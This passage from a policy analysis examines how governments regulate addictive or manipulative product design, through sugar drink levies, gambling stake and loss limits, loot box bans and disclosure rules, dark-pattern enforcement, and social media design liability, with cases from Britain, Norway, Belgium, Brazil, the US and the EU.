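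Cook County in Illinois, which includes Chicago, repealed its drinks tax after four months in 2017. Powell and Leider (2020), in *Evaluation of Changes in Beverage Prices and Volume Sold*, found that prices and sales returned to their earlier levels. They concluded that the tax had not changed how people saw sweet drinks. Smoke-free laws may have changed behavior even in places they didn't cover, but a few months of higher drink prices created no lasting habit. A recipe change might last longer, since a company that has sold a less sugary drink for years has little reason to risk changing it again.

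### New taxes and Britain's extension

Recent taxes mostly take sugar content into account.

| Place | What the tax depends on | What a maker saves by cutting sugar | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Volume | Nothing | In force since January 2017 |
| Britain | Volume, at a rate set by sugar content | A large sum, but only on crossing a threshold | In force since April 2018; wider from January 2028 |
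| Jamaica | Grams of sugar or sweetener | A little for every gram | In force since May 2026 |
| Germany | Sugar content, in tiers | A sum on crossing each threshold | Draft approved in October 2026; planned for January 2028 |

Jamaica Gleaner's *Friday licensing deadline for beverage firms under new sugar tax* (2026) reports that Jamaica changed its planned tax on volume after industry protests. The new tax is 0.22 Jamaican dollars per gram of sugar, with no threshold for makers to stop at when they cut sugar. Henry's *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks* (2026) and FoodBev Media's *Germany approves sugar tax on drinks from 2028* describe Germany's plans.

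Britain will lower the sugar threshold for its soft drinks tax from 5 to 4.5 grams per 100 ml on 1 January 2028 and extend the tax to milk-based and plant-based drinks with added sugar. The government had first proposed 4 grams (*Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, 2025). HMRC, the tax authority, published draft legislation in July 2026 (*Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, 2026).

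The IFS expects the extension to cover another 12 percent of soft drinks sold but to cut the average person's intake by only 0.3 calories a day. A company whose drink has 4.9 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres can get below the lower threshold by removing half a gram.

The IFS also criticizes the rates because the sweetest drinks are taxed the least per gram of sugar. At the current rates of 19.4p and 25.9p a litre, the tax is about 0.39p per gram for a drink with 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml and about 0.24p for one with 11 grams. Raising the top rate by 7p would cut average intake as much as the planned extension, and would do more for the households that buy the most sugar. Ministers considered a new rate for drinks with 10 grams or more but dropped it before the 2025 consultation, according to BMJ Group's *Changes to UK soft drinks tax are a missed opportunity*.

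### Using the seller's own tests

A drinks company already tests recipes to find the one that sells best. Under a tiered levy, which taxes drinks with more sugar at a higher rate, a lower-sugar recipe that sells slightly worse may earn more. The company's chemists then use the same kind of testing to find the least sugar that customers will accept, and they know far more about this than a health ministry does.

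An appeal to buyers has to reach millions of people and work again at every purchase. The Texas lessons about junk food, for example, took two days of class time. Only a few companies have to decide to change a recipe, and the change also reaches children who ignored the lessons and adults who don't want to cut down. Rose's argument for changing everyone's risk a little applies here, although the benefits may be uneven. Andreyeva and colleagues cite an early British evaluation in which sugar bought in taxed drinks fell by 24 percent overall but by only 9 percent in the poorest group.

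The best evidence that less sugar in drinks can affect weight comes from a Dutch trial by Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012). They gave 641 children one small can a day for 18 months, either with sugar or with sweetener. The children couldn't tell which they had, and those on the sugar-free version gained about 1 kg less. But each sugary can contained 104 calories. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a cut of 18 calories a day would reduce weight gain by less than 200 grams, which is hard to detect in a whole population.

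Nina Rogers and colleagues (2023) found that, 19 months after the levy took effect, obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 in English schools was 1.6 percentage points below the earlier trend, a relative fall of 8 percent. They found no overall change in boys of the same age or in children aged 4 and 5. The levy applied to the whole country at once, so there was no untaxed group in England to compare with, and it's unclear why it would help only older girls.

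Evidence from flat taxes is weaker still. Andreyeva and colleagues found five studies of body weight, all on small American sales taxes, and four showed no effect. Larger taxes may have more effect, but to find out, researchers would need to follow people's weight for years in places that keep the tax.

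## Gambling machines and loot boxes: rules on product design

In April 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on betting-shop roulette machines from £100 to £2, and the shops complied from the first day. In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator ruled that paid loot boxes, video-game purchases whose contents the game picks at random, were illegal. Four years later, 82 of the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still had them. Betting shops obeyed the British rule because each one needs a licence that it can lose, a risk that few game companies selling through an app store face.

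### What a law can change in a slot machine

The stake and the speed of play are the two simplest features of a gambling machine to regulate, because an inspector can read the stake on the screen and time the play with a stopwatch.

Another feature is the near miss, in which two jackpot symbols land on the line and the third stops just above it. On old mechanical reels this happened by chance. A modern machine draws each reel's position from a longer hidden list, and the maker can give the blank next to the jackpot symbol more places on that list than the symbol, so the jackpot stops just off the line far more often than on it. In the late 1980s Nevada's regulators stopped one manufacturer from choosing a near miss to display after a spin had already lost, but they left the weighted lists legal. It isn't clear how much near misses affect players. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, who reviewed the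 research in 2020 and ran new experiments, found little sign that near misses keep people playing longer.

There is better evidence on losses that look like wins. A player on a twenty-line machine may bet 5p on each line, £1 in all, and win 30p on one of them. The machine flashes and plays a tune, although she has lost 70p. Dixon and colleagues (2010) measured the sweat response of 40 novices playing a slot machine and found that these disguised losses aroused them about as much as real wins, and more than ordinary losses. On a machine with many lines, disguised losses can be more common than real wins, so an hour of steady losing may feel like a run of small successes.

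In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes how the Las Vegas gambling industry designs for long, unbroken sessions, which it measures as "time on device". Comfortable seats, credits in place of coins and buttons in place of a lever remove reasons to pause. Mollie, the hotel worker whom Akerlof and Shiller discuss, told Schüll that she played to keep playing and stay in a "zone" where nothing else mattered. A warning about the odds is of little use to a player like her, but a compulsory break interrupts the zone.

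### What an hour of play costs

The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. A player's expected loss is

expected hourly loss = stake × spins per hour × house edge

British betting-shop roulette allowed one spin every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, with a house edge of 2.7 percent. A player staking £100 a spin had an expected loss of £486 an hour; at £2 a spin it is £9.72.

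Online slots in Britain had no legal maximum stake until 2025. The limit became £5 a spin in April for players aged 25 and over, and £2 in May for those aged 18 to 24. A 2021 rule required at least 2.5 seconds between spins, which allows up to 1,440 an hour. The table assumes a house edge of 4 percent for online slots and 8 percent for the slot games on betting-shop machines, though real games vary around both figures.

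| Game | Maximum stake | Seconds per spin | House edge | Expected loss in an hour at full stake and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 20 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Betting-shop roulette since | £2 | 20 | 2.7% | £10 |
| Slot game on the same machine | £2 | 2.5 | 8% | £230 |
| Online slot, aged 25 and over | £5 | 2.5 | 4% | £288 |
| Online slot, aged 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 | 4% | £115 |

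Few people play at full stake and speed for an hour. Someone who makes 600 spins at £1 on the online slot can expect to lose £24. But the table shows that a £2 stake leads to small expected losses at roulette and large ones on a fast slot game, so a rule that limits only the stake still allows large losses when play is fast.

Individual results also vary widely around the average. If many people had each bet £100 on red for 180 spins under the old rules, they would have lost £486 on average, but about a third would have finished ahead and roughly one in six would have lost £1,800 or more. At £2 a spin, the same third would finish ahead, and the unlucky sixth would lose £36 or more. The stake cut therefore most helped the people with the worst luck, who are also the most tempted to keep playing to win their money back.

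Slot results are more skewed than roulette results. Much of the money returned to players comes in rare large prizes. These lower the average loss, so a typical session costs more than the average suggests.

### Britain after the stake cut

Roulette income from the machines almost vanished after April 2019. Some play moved to the £2 slot games on the same machines, but not enough to replace the lost income. That summer, William Hill announced it would close about 700 shops.

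Paddy Power and Betfred responded to the £2 limit within days by introducing roulette-style games that it didn't cover, in which customers could bet much more on a numbered result. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, warned them, and both companies withdrew the games. They had a strong reason to give way quickly because they depended on the commission for their licences.

Nobody has cleanly measured how much of the lost roulette play moved online, because the pandemic closed the shops less than a year after the stake cut and online slots were already growing. A gambler who moved from a £2 roulette machine to an online slot in 2020 could legally stake far more per spin than the shop allowed, until the 2025 limits removed most of that difference.

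Those online limits have so far had a modest effect on companies' income. Gambling Commission figures show that income from online slots was still higher in the first quarter after the limits began than a year earlier. Most spins were already well below £5, so the limit affects a small group of heavy players, and a national total can hide a large change for them. Later figures are harder to interpret because the government raised the tax on online casino games from 21 to 40 percent in April 2026. A better measure would be the monthly losses, on both licensed and unlicensed sites, of players who used to stake more than £5.

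Since 2021, Britain has also barred licensed online slots from spinning automatically and from playing the sounds and images of a win when the payout is no more than the stake. These rules apply Dixon's finding almost directly, and they cost licensed companies little more than a software update.

### Norway removes its machines

In the early 2000s, slot machines stood in shops, kiosks and petrol stations all over Norway, and they took more money than any other form of gambling. Parliament voted in 2003 to hand them to the state gambling company, Norsk Tipping. Private operators fought the plan in court and lost. The government banned the machines from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed all the machines a year later.

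For more than a year, Norway had no legal slot machines outside a few special cases. Norsk Tipping then introduced a smaller number of its own. Players have to use a personal card, take breaks imposed by the machine, and stop when they reach the loss limit. The first limits were 400 kroner a day and 2,200 kroner a month, about £220 at the time.

With a stake limit, how much a player loses in an evening still depends on the speed of play, the house edge and how long the player stays. Norway's loss limit caps losses at 2,200 kroner a month regardless of these factors. Players do not have to set the limit themselves, as they do with the commitment devices described earlier. The drawback is that the state company records everyone's play.

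Ingeborg Lund (2009) surveyed Norwegians before and after the machines were removed. People who had played them gambled less often and reported fewer gambling problems, and she found no sign that an illegal market had replaced the machines or that many players had switched to other games. Ingeborg Rossow and Marianne Bang Hansen reached a similar conclusion in 2016 after reviewing sales figures, surveys and calls to the national helpline. There was no control group, but the change was abrupt and several independent measures moved the same way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

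The reform worked well for gambling machines in places like petrol stations, but much less well for gambling on phones. Foreign online casinos marketed heavily to Norwegians in the 2010s, and national surveys found problem gambling rising again towards the end of the decade. Norway has banned banks from processing payments to these casinos since 2010, and since 2025 it has been able to order internet providers to block their websites.

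### Belgium's loot box ban

Like a slot machine, a loot box takes the player's money, builds suspense with an animation, and gives a random result. Loot boxes usually have no cash prize, so most countries' gambling laws don't cover them. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission decided that Belgian law did cover them, and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a gambling licence.

In mid-2022 the loot box researcher Leon Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. His paper *Breaking Ban* reported that 82 percent still sold random rewards, as did 80.2 percent of the games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. In mid-2021, *What are the odds?* found loot boxes in 77 percent of the top iPhone games in Britain, which had no ban. The lists and dates differ, so the five-point gap means little, but the two figures show no clear effect of the Belgian ban.

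MCV's *Belgium isn't enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* names Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix among the companies that stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium. Their compliance may have made things worse in one respect, because when a law-abiding company withdraws a game, a company that ignores the law moves up the chart, and some of the first company's players may follow. One of the study's reviewers objected that Nintendo's fans might not play anything else, and Xiao has no data on where they went.

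Blocks on players in Belgium were also weak. Xiao could still open various British loot boxes from there. A reviewer pointed out that this doesn't prove that players deliberately evade the blocks, but *Banning loot boxes for minors* (Spritzer, Fortim and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Belgian adolescents who did so with second accounts or a VPN, which disguises a user's location. The heaviest spenders are probably the most willing to take that trouble. In one data set that Xiao and his co-workers cite, the top 1 percent of spenders produced 26.3 percent of all loot box revenue. If they alone evaded a ban, about a quarter of the spending would remain.

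In *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, Karhulahti (2022), who handled the study's peer review, accepted its count but urged caution about calling the ban ineffective. He compared the ban with Finland's bicycle helmet rule, which carries no fine, yet helmet use there rose from 35 to 60 percent over the years. He also questioned how to count games in which players can reach loot boxes only indirectly, for example by buying a pass and then playing for the tokens that open them.

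Companies still advertise to Belgian customers, so Belgium's ban does not work like the helmet rule. Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the landscape of illegal advertising of loot boxes in Belgium*, searched Meta's public archive of adverts for 372 games with loot boxes or simulated casino play. Of the 174 games advertised in the Netherlands, where loot boxes are legal, 170 were also advertised in Belgium. The researchers examined up to ten recent adverts for each game, 1,574 in total, which had at least 4.5 million views. Almost three quarters of these adverts could have reached people under 21, who are too young for most legal online gambling in Belgium.

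The Gaming Commission conceded in December 2024 that the ban was difficult to enforce. A month later, in a case against Apple, a court in Antwerp held that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Apple could be liable for them. The parties settled before the Court of Justice answered.

### Telling players the odds

Many governments prefer disclosure rules, which allow companies to sell loot boxes but require them to publish the chance of each reward. China made this a legal requirement. In *Gaming the system*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing Chinese iPhone games, and found published odds for all but 4.4 percent of them. In Britain, where disclosure was then a voluntary industry rule, *What are the odds?* put compliance at about 64 percent.

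Chinese companies did little more than the law required when disclosing loot box odds. Only five of the games with loot boxes, or 5.5 percent, showed the odds automatically on the purchase page. Others put them behind a button or on a website. Publishers of native adverts handle their labels in much the same way, and for the same reason. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee even minimal compliance. Huang, Xiao and Xiong (2026) report in *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* that many companies in Taiwan fall short of a similar law.

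Displaying the odds prominently may not help much either. Suppose a box costs £2 and contains one of ten characters, each with a 10 percent chance. A player who wants all ten will need just over 29 boxes on average, or about £59, because the later boxes mostly contain duplicates. The last missing character takes ten boxes on average. Real games add limited-time characters, several currencies, and odds that improve after a run of bad luck. Xiao (2022) argues that most loot boxes are too complex for disclosure alone to protect people, and that companies could instead redesign them, since software is easy to change.

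The Netherlands tried guidelines under ordinary consumer law. Games had to show prices in euros, publish the odds of each reward, tell customers in the app store about loot boxes and in-game purchases, and not press children to buy. Xiao (2025), in *Failing to protect the online consumer*, found that compliance with most of these rules was around 10 percent or almost nil, including among leading companies that almost certainly knew them. But every game complied with the duty to disclose that it had in-game purchases of any kind. Regulators had enforced that rule, and Apple had built the notice into its store, so the game companies had to do almost nothing.

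Britain left the regulation of loot boxes to the industry. In July 2023 the trade body Ukie published eleven principles, including one that under-18s should need a parent's consent to buy loot boxes. It told mobilegamer.biz that companies that ignored the principles could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores. Xiao's team checked the top 100 iPhone games before and after the principles took full effect in July 2024. None had effective age checks before purchases, and fewer than a quarter of those with loot boxes disclosed them. According to the summary published by the Royal Society (2025), none of the non-compliant games came into compliance or was taken off sale.

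Ukie rejected the findings and took its concerns to the government department responsible, as Figueiredo (2025) reports in *UK gaming sector pushes back against study criticizing loot box use*. Ukie has also questioned Xiao's methods and motives. He openly argues for stricter law, which is a reason to check his work. But the games are publicly available, and Ukie could settle most of the dispute by publishing its own count or a list of the companies it has fined.

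### Australia and Brazil

Australia regulates loot boxes and simulated gambling in games through age ratings. Since September 2024, newly rated games with paid loot boxes have received at least an M, which means the authorities don't recommend them for children under 15. The M rating is only advice, so a ten-year-old can still legally play these games and buy the boxes. Games that simulate gambling get an R18+, which shops must enforce. Games rated earlier generally keep their old rating until a change to the game requires a new one.

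Brazil has the strictest new law on loot boxes. Article 20 of the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025) bans them in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. The definition covers any paid purchase of random virtual items or advantages whose contents the player can't know beforehand, so companies can't avoid the ban by publishing the odds. The ban also doesn't depend on whether a reward without cash value counts as a prize, the question that keeps most gambling laws from covering loot boxes. Penalties include fines of up to 10 percent of a group's Brazilian revenue, and a court can order internet providers to block a service. The European Union is also considering limits on gambling-like features in games for minors.

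A publisher can comply in three ways, according to Veja's *Os jogos na mira do governo por sistema de recompensas*. It can check ages and switch loot boxes off for minors, offer a version without them, or remove them in Brazil altogether. Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*, shut minors out of five games by re-rating them 18+ the day before enforcement began on 17 March 2026, according to Insider Gaming's *Multiple Riot Games Titles Banned for Under-18s in Brazil* (2026). Adults must prove their age with a tax number, payment card, identity document or face scan. Riot expects the old ratings to return by early 2027, presumably after it has changed what it sells, much as drink makers can avoid the sugar levy by changing their recipes.

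By October 2026 the justice ministry had found that six of the 15 most popular games with loot boxes still had no age checks, among them *Call of Duty*, *Genshin Impact* and *Counter-Strike 2*. The ministry called the survey preliminary and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, according to Correio Braziliense's *Governo quer aperto na fiscalização sobre jogos com loot boxes* (2026). Having age checks in nine of the 15 games after about six months is far better than Belgium managed, but large companies make these games. Spritzer and colleagues warn that compliance will be much harder to secure among the millions of small developers in the mobile market.

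Companies that give up loot boxes will probably replace them with something else. Those that have already done so often switched to battle passes. A player buys a pass once, then unlocks its rewards by playing regularly before a deadline. The rewards are fixed, so this removes the gamble, but it gives the player a new reason to come back every day.

### Why the rule holds in a betting shop and fails in an app store

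Suppose, using invented figures, that a game earns €200,000 a year in Belgium from loot boxes, and the fine for selling them is €1 million. If the regulator pursues one such game in a hundred each year, the expected fine is €10,000 a year, so ignoring the law is profitable. A larger fine would deter a company based on another continent only if it were more than twenty times as large and the company expected to have to pay it.

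A British betting company can't legally take a bet without a licence, so the regulator knows who all the legal sellers are and can remove any of them from the market. Before a gambling machine reaches a shop, a test laboratory checks that it follows the rules. A company that loses business to a competitor that breaks the rules also has a reason to report it.

Design rules can bind software as well as physical machines. Britain's stake and speed limits apply to online slots because the companies that offer them need licences. Neither those limits nor Britain's self-exclusion register covers casinos that never applied for a licence. Norway's rules similarly held for the machines that its state company owned, but weakened when foreign websites took over.

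App stores already work much like licensing offices. Apple and Google approve every game before it goes on sale and can remove it in a day. The only Dutch rule that every company followed was the one Apple had built in. Governments could require the stores to refuse games with unlawful loot boxes. The stores have little reason to do this voluntarily, because they take a commission of up to 30 percent on what players spend.

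Brazil is testing that route. Article 12 of its law requires app stores and operating systems to determine users' ages and pass a signal to games, though game providers remain responsible for their own checks. In June 2026 a children's court in Brasília also ordered several platforms to pay damages over loot boxes that others had designed. The court awarded damages of 50 million reais each against Apple and Microsoft, 40 million each against Google and Sony, and 15 million against the game developer Riot, according to Correio Braziliense's *Justiça do DF condena big techs e empresas de jogos a indenizações* (2026). The companies can appeal, and the court's orders to show warnings and odds, check ages and offer refunds take effect only once the judgment is final.

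## Dark patterns and addictive design in court and in law

Regulators have had the most success against designs that trick people into paying, because they can identify the customers and order refunds. Designs that keep people scrolling are harder to regulate, but a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for such designs in March 2026, and the European Commission has proposed a law that would let adults turn them off.

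### Tricks on the screen

In 2010 the British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Refusing takes more effort than accepting | One click starts a subscription, but only a phone call ends it |
| Preselection | The seller fills in the answer | A ticked box adds insurance to a flight |
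| Trick question | The wording leads people to the wrong button | "Cancel your subscription?" with the buttons "Cancel" and "Continue" |
| Hidden information | The important term is easy to miss | The price after a free trial appears in pale grey type |
| Nagging | The request returns until the user gives in | An app asks to send notifications every time it opens |
| False urgency | The seller invents a shortage or deadline | A countdown starts again when the page reloads |

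In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults an identity-theft protection plan that participants believed was real. A control group could accept or decline with one click. In the mild dark-pattern version, the page recommended accepting, and people who declined had to get through more screens and give a reason. The aggressive version added a trick question and pages of information that people had to wait through.

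Strahilevitz (2022) presented figures to California's privacy regulator showing that 11 percent of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26 percent of people shown mild dark patterns and 42 percent of those shown aggressive ones. If people who quit the experiment count as refusing, the last two figures fall to 25 and 37 percent. At those rates, a neutral page would sign up 110 of every 1,000 visitors and the mild page 250, so more than half of the mild page's customers would have refused a neutral offer.

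The adjustment also implies that roughly one person in eight quit the aggressive version, and very few quit the mild one. The Regulatory Review's *Dark Patterns Cannot Stay in the Dark* (2022) notes that the mild designs influenced people without annoying them. A company that tests for both sign-ups and complaints may therefore settle on mild designs, which also give regulators fewer complaints to act on.

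Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction all made people more likely to accept a plan, while the plan's price did not drive their decisions. A competitor with a cheaper plan would therefore offer people little protection against these tactics.

Knowing what to look for doesn't help much either. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up study in which Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and others built dark patterns into a video website's privacy settings and told participants to choose the most private options. Many still gave up private information, even though they understood the task.

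These designs are common. ICPEN (2024), a network of consumer protection authorities, checked 642 traders that sell subscriptions and found at least one dark pattern at 75.7 percent of them and two or more at 66.8 percent. The authorities did not sample the web at random, and they did not report whether the practices broke any law, according to beSpacific's *Results of Review of Use of Dark Patterns Affecting Subscription Services, Privacy*. A parallel check of privacy choices found a dark pattern on about 97 percent of sites and apps, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's latest figure for popular shopping sites and apps is over 80 percent (TechCentral.ie, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). These counts use different definitions and samples, so they can't show whether dark patterns are spreading.

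### Fortnite, Prime and the cancel button

The United States has no general law against dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on an old ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on a 2010 law that requires online subscription sellers to state their terms clearly, get consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over unwanted purchases and a $275 million penalty for breaches of children's privacy. The FTC alleged that the game's confusing buttons charged players who were only trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. It also said that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

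The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 for signing people up for Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

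In 2022, under pressure from European regulators, Amazon agreed to let customers in the EU cancel Prime in two clicks, but it kept a longer process for American customers until shortly before the FTC sued it.

The FTC also tried to require every seller to make cancelling as easy as signing up, through its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The law requires that analysis when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year.

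The court objected to the procedure, so the FTC can still write such a rule, and it restarted the process in early 2026. Meanwhile it still sues companies one at a time, and some states, including California, have their own cancellation laws. The Amazon case took more than two years to settle, and a smaller seller with the same kind of cancellation page may reasonably expect that the FTC will never sue it.

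### Can a feed be negligent?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. This is an obstacle for people harmed by social media that cheated shoppers do not face. Lawyers have therefore based claims on the product instead of the posts. Under negligence law, a company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. For example, a carmaker that fits bad brakes is liable regardless of where the driver was going.

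An appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that showed users' speed on their photos and videos, and parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 did not block the case, because the parents blamed Snap for designing the filter rather than for publishing anyone's message.

A Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM. She testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to disregard the content she had watched. She had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor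 in her harm, not the only cause.

On 25 March 2026 the jury decided that Meta and YouTube knew or should have known that their platforms were dangerous for minors, and that they had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with her, one more than the law required. Meta bears 70 percent of the responsibility, or $4.2 million of the total, and YouTube bears the rest.

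Meta argued that KGM's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube described itself as closer to television than to social media, and said she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That average is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Shorts launched in 2020, when she was already a teenager, and an average over several years can hide months of heavy use. Meta's point about her home life is harder to answer, because no jury can observe how KGM would have fared without Instagram. In experiments, taking a break from social media has had small average effects, which don't show how social media affected any one person.

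Any appeal will probably have to address how far a feed's design can be separated from its content. The companies can argue that the posts caused the harm, since an endless supply of dull videos would hook nobody. KGM's side can reply that the same videos would do less harm if the feed stopped after ten minutes.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, accusing Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. That law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so the sum implies at least 75,000 violations. The state's separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance went to a judge, who could order changes to the platforms.

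Meta and YouTube disputed the Los Angeles verdict and said they would consider their legal options, including appeals. The judge has the final say on the amount awarded. TikTok and Snap had settled with KGM before the trial. Thousands of similar suits were pending at the time, including hundreds in California. School districts and states have brought many of the federal suits.

Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, so it takes in $4.2 million about every eleven minutes. If 2,000 cases ended the same way, Meta would owe $8.4 billion, which might be enough to make it redesign a feed. Adding warnings would cost less and would address the part of the verdict about failing to warn.

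### The Commission's case against endless scrolling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 10 July 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done neither properly for the design of Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about how long minors spend on the apps at night. The Commission also found that parental controls work only for parents with the skill and time to learn them, and that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those Meta switches on for teenagers. Similarly, people in the screen-time experiments often extended the limits they had chosen.

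The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in effective breaks and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. It had reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February. Meta can reply before the Commission makes a decision, and the maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue.

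The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the Digital Services Act neither bans nor defines addictive design, and questions whether the Commission can force a platform to redesign itself on such a vague basis. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also calls the legal basis contestable. The objection is strongest against the specific remedies, since a company can reduce a risk in many ways. It is weaker against the charge that Meta ignored its own data on night-time use, because the Act clearly requires the largest platforms to assess their risks.

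### What the Digital Fairness Act would do

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a law written for these problems. It would be a single regulation for the whole EU, replacing a 2005 directive that each member state had turned into its own national law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal.

According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), Article 10 of the EU Digital Fairness Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people into decisions they would not otherwise make. An annex lists ten dark patterns that are always unlawful, including false scarcity claims and preselected paid extras. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito et al., 2026) notes that the Commission could extend this list without a new law, and that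 Article 29 forbids designs that undermine the Act's other digital rules.

Article 17 covers features that a company intends to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that it could foresee having that effect. The table shows how the proposal would treat adults and minors.

| Feature | Adults | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and endless feeds, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for regular use, simulated relationships | Allowed, with an off switch | Not available |
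| Paid loot boxes | Allowed if the game shows the odds and lets players switch them off | Banned |
| In-game currency bought with money | Allowed, with its real-money value shown | Off until a parent approves |
| Paying to win or to progress | Allowed | Banned |
| Adverts based on profiling | Banned if they use sensitive personal data | Banned |

The rules for minors apply when a service targets minors or the company is reasonably certain that minors use it. On several of these points, social networks and some other services would instead follow the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026. As with the Digital Services Act, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, though only in large cross-border cases.

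The proposal does not define "compulsive or excessive," and almost any popular feature encourages use. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* suggests that a company's own data may settle the question, because a company that has tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable. Article 34 would let courts and regulators demand evidence of how a design works and how it affects consumers. A company's test records showing which version held people longest could then become evidence against it.

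### Off switch or off by default

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says it rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had asked companies to be required to turn off by default any features that encourage people to spend more time or money. Several members of the European Parliament agree with her, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called the off switch a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that many consumers want these features and that adults should have a choice.

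Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that such features be opt-in. The figure is weak evidence of what Europeans want, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action and everyone who didn't reply.

The phone-limit experiment in the United States offers some support to each side. Many participants did not want to change their phone use, as Virkkunen would expect, but far more people set limits when a survey guided them than had found a limiting app on their own. Few people who want an off switch are likely to find one deep in a settings menu. If autoplay were off by default, someone who likes it would have to turn it on once, which is a smaller burden than searching through menus late at night with the next video already playing.

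The Commission's two positions are also hard to reconcile. In July it told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default for all users, but in November it proposed letting other companies leave them on for adults. It can defend the difference by pointing to Meta's size, but an app's small size doesn't help a person who can't stop watching.

### How cookie consent went wrong

Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the off switch will repeat the history of cookie banners. Cookies are small files that websites use to recognize visitors, often so that advertisers can track them across sites. A 2009 amendment to EU privacy law required websites to get consent before using cookies that the service doesn't need, and the General Data Protection Regulation set a stricter standard for that consent in 2018.

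Websites wrote their own consent requests. Jotwell describes the usual result, in which a bright "accept" button covers the page, while people who refuse have to get through several screens of confusing choices. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The rule was meant to protect people, but the requests had become dark patterns themselves, and people saw them so often that they stopped reading them.

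Enforcement improved some cookie banners. In January 2022 the French privacy regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took several clicks and accepting them took one. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe within months.

The comparison with cookies also weakens the case for requiring features like autoplay to be off by default. The law already requires tracking cookies to be off by default, and companies got around that by pressing people to turn them on. If the law did the same for autoplay, an app could show users a large button every day offering "the full experience". An off-by-default rule would therefore also need the proposed bans on nagging and complicated refusals, and a regulator willing to fine companies quickly.

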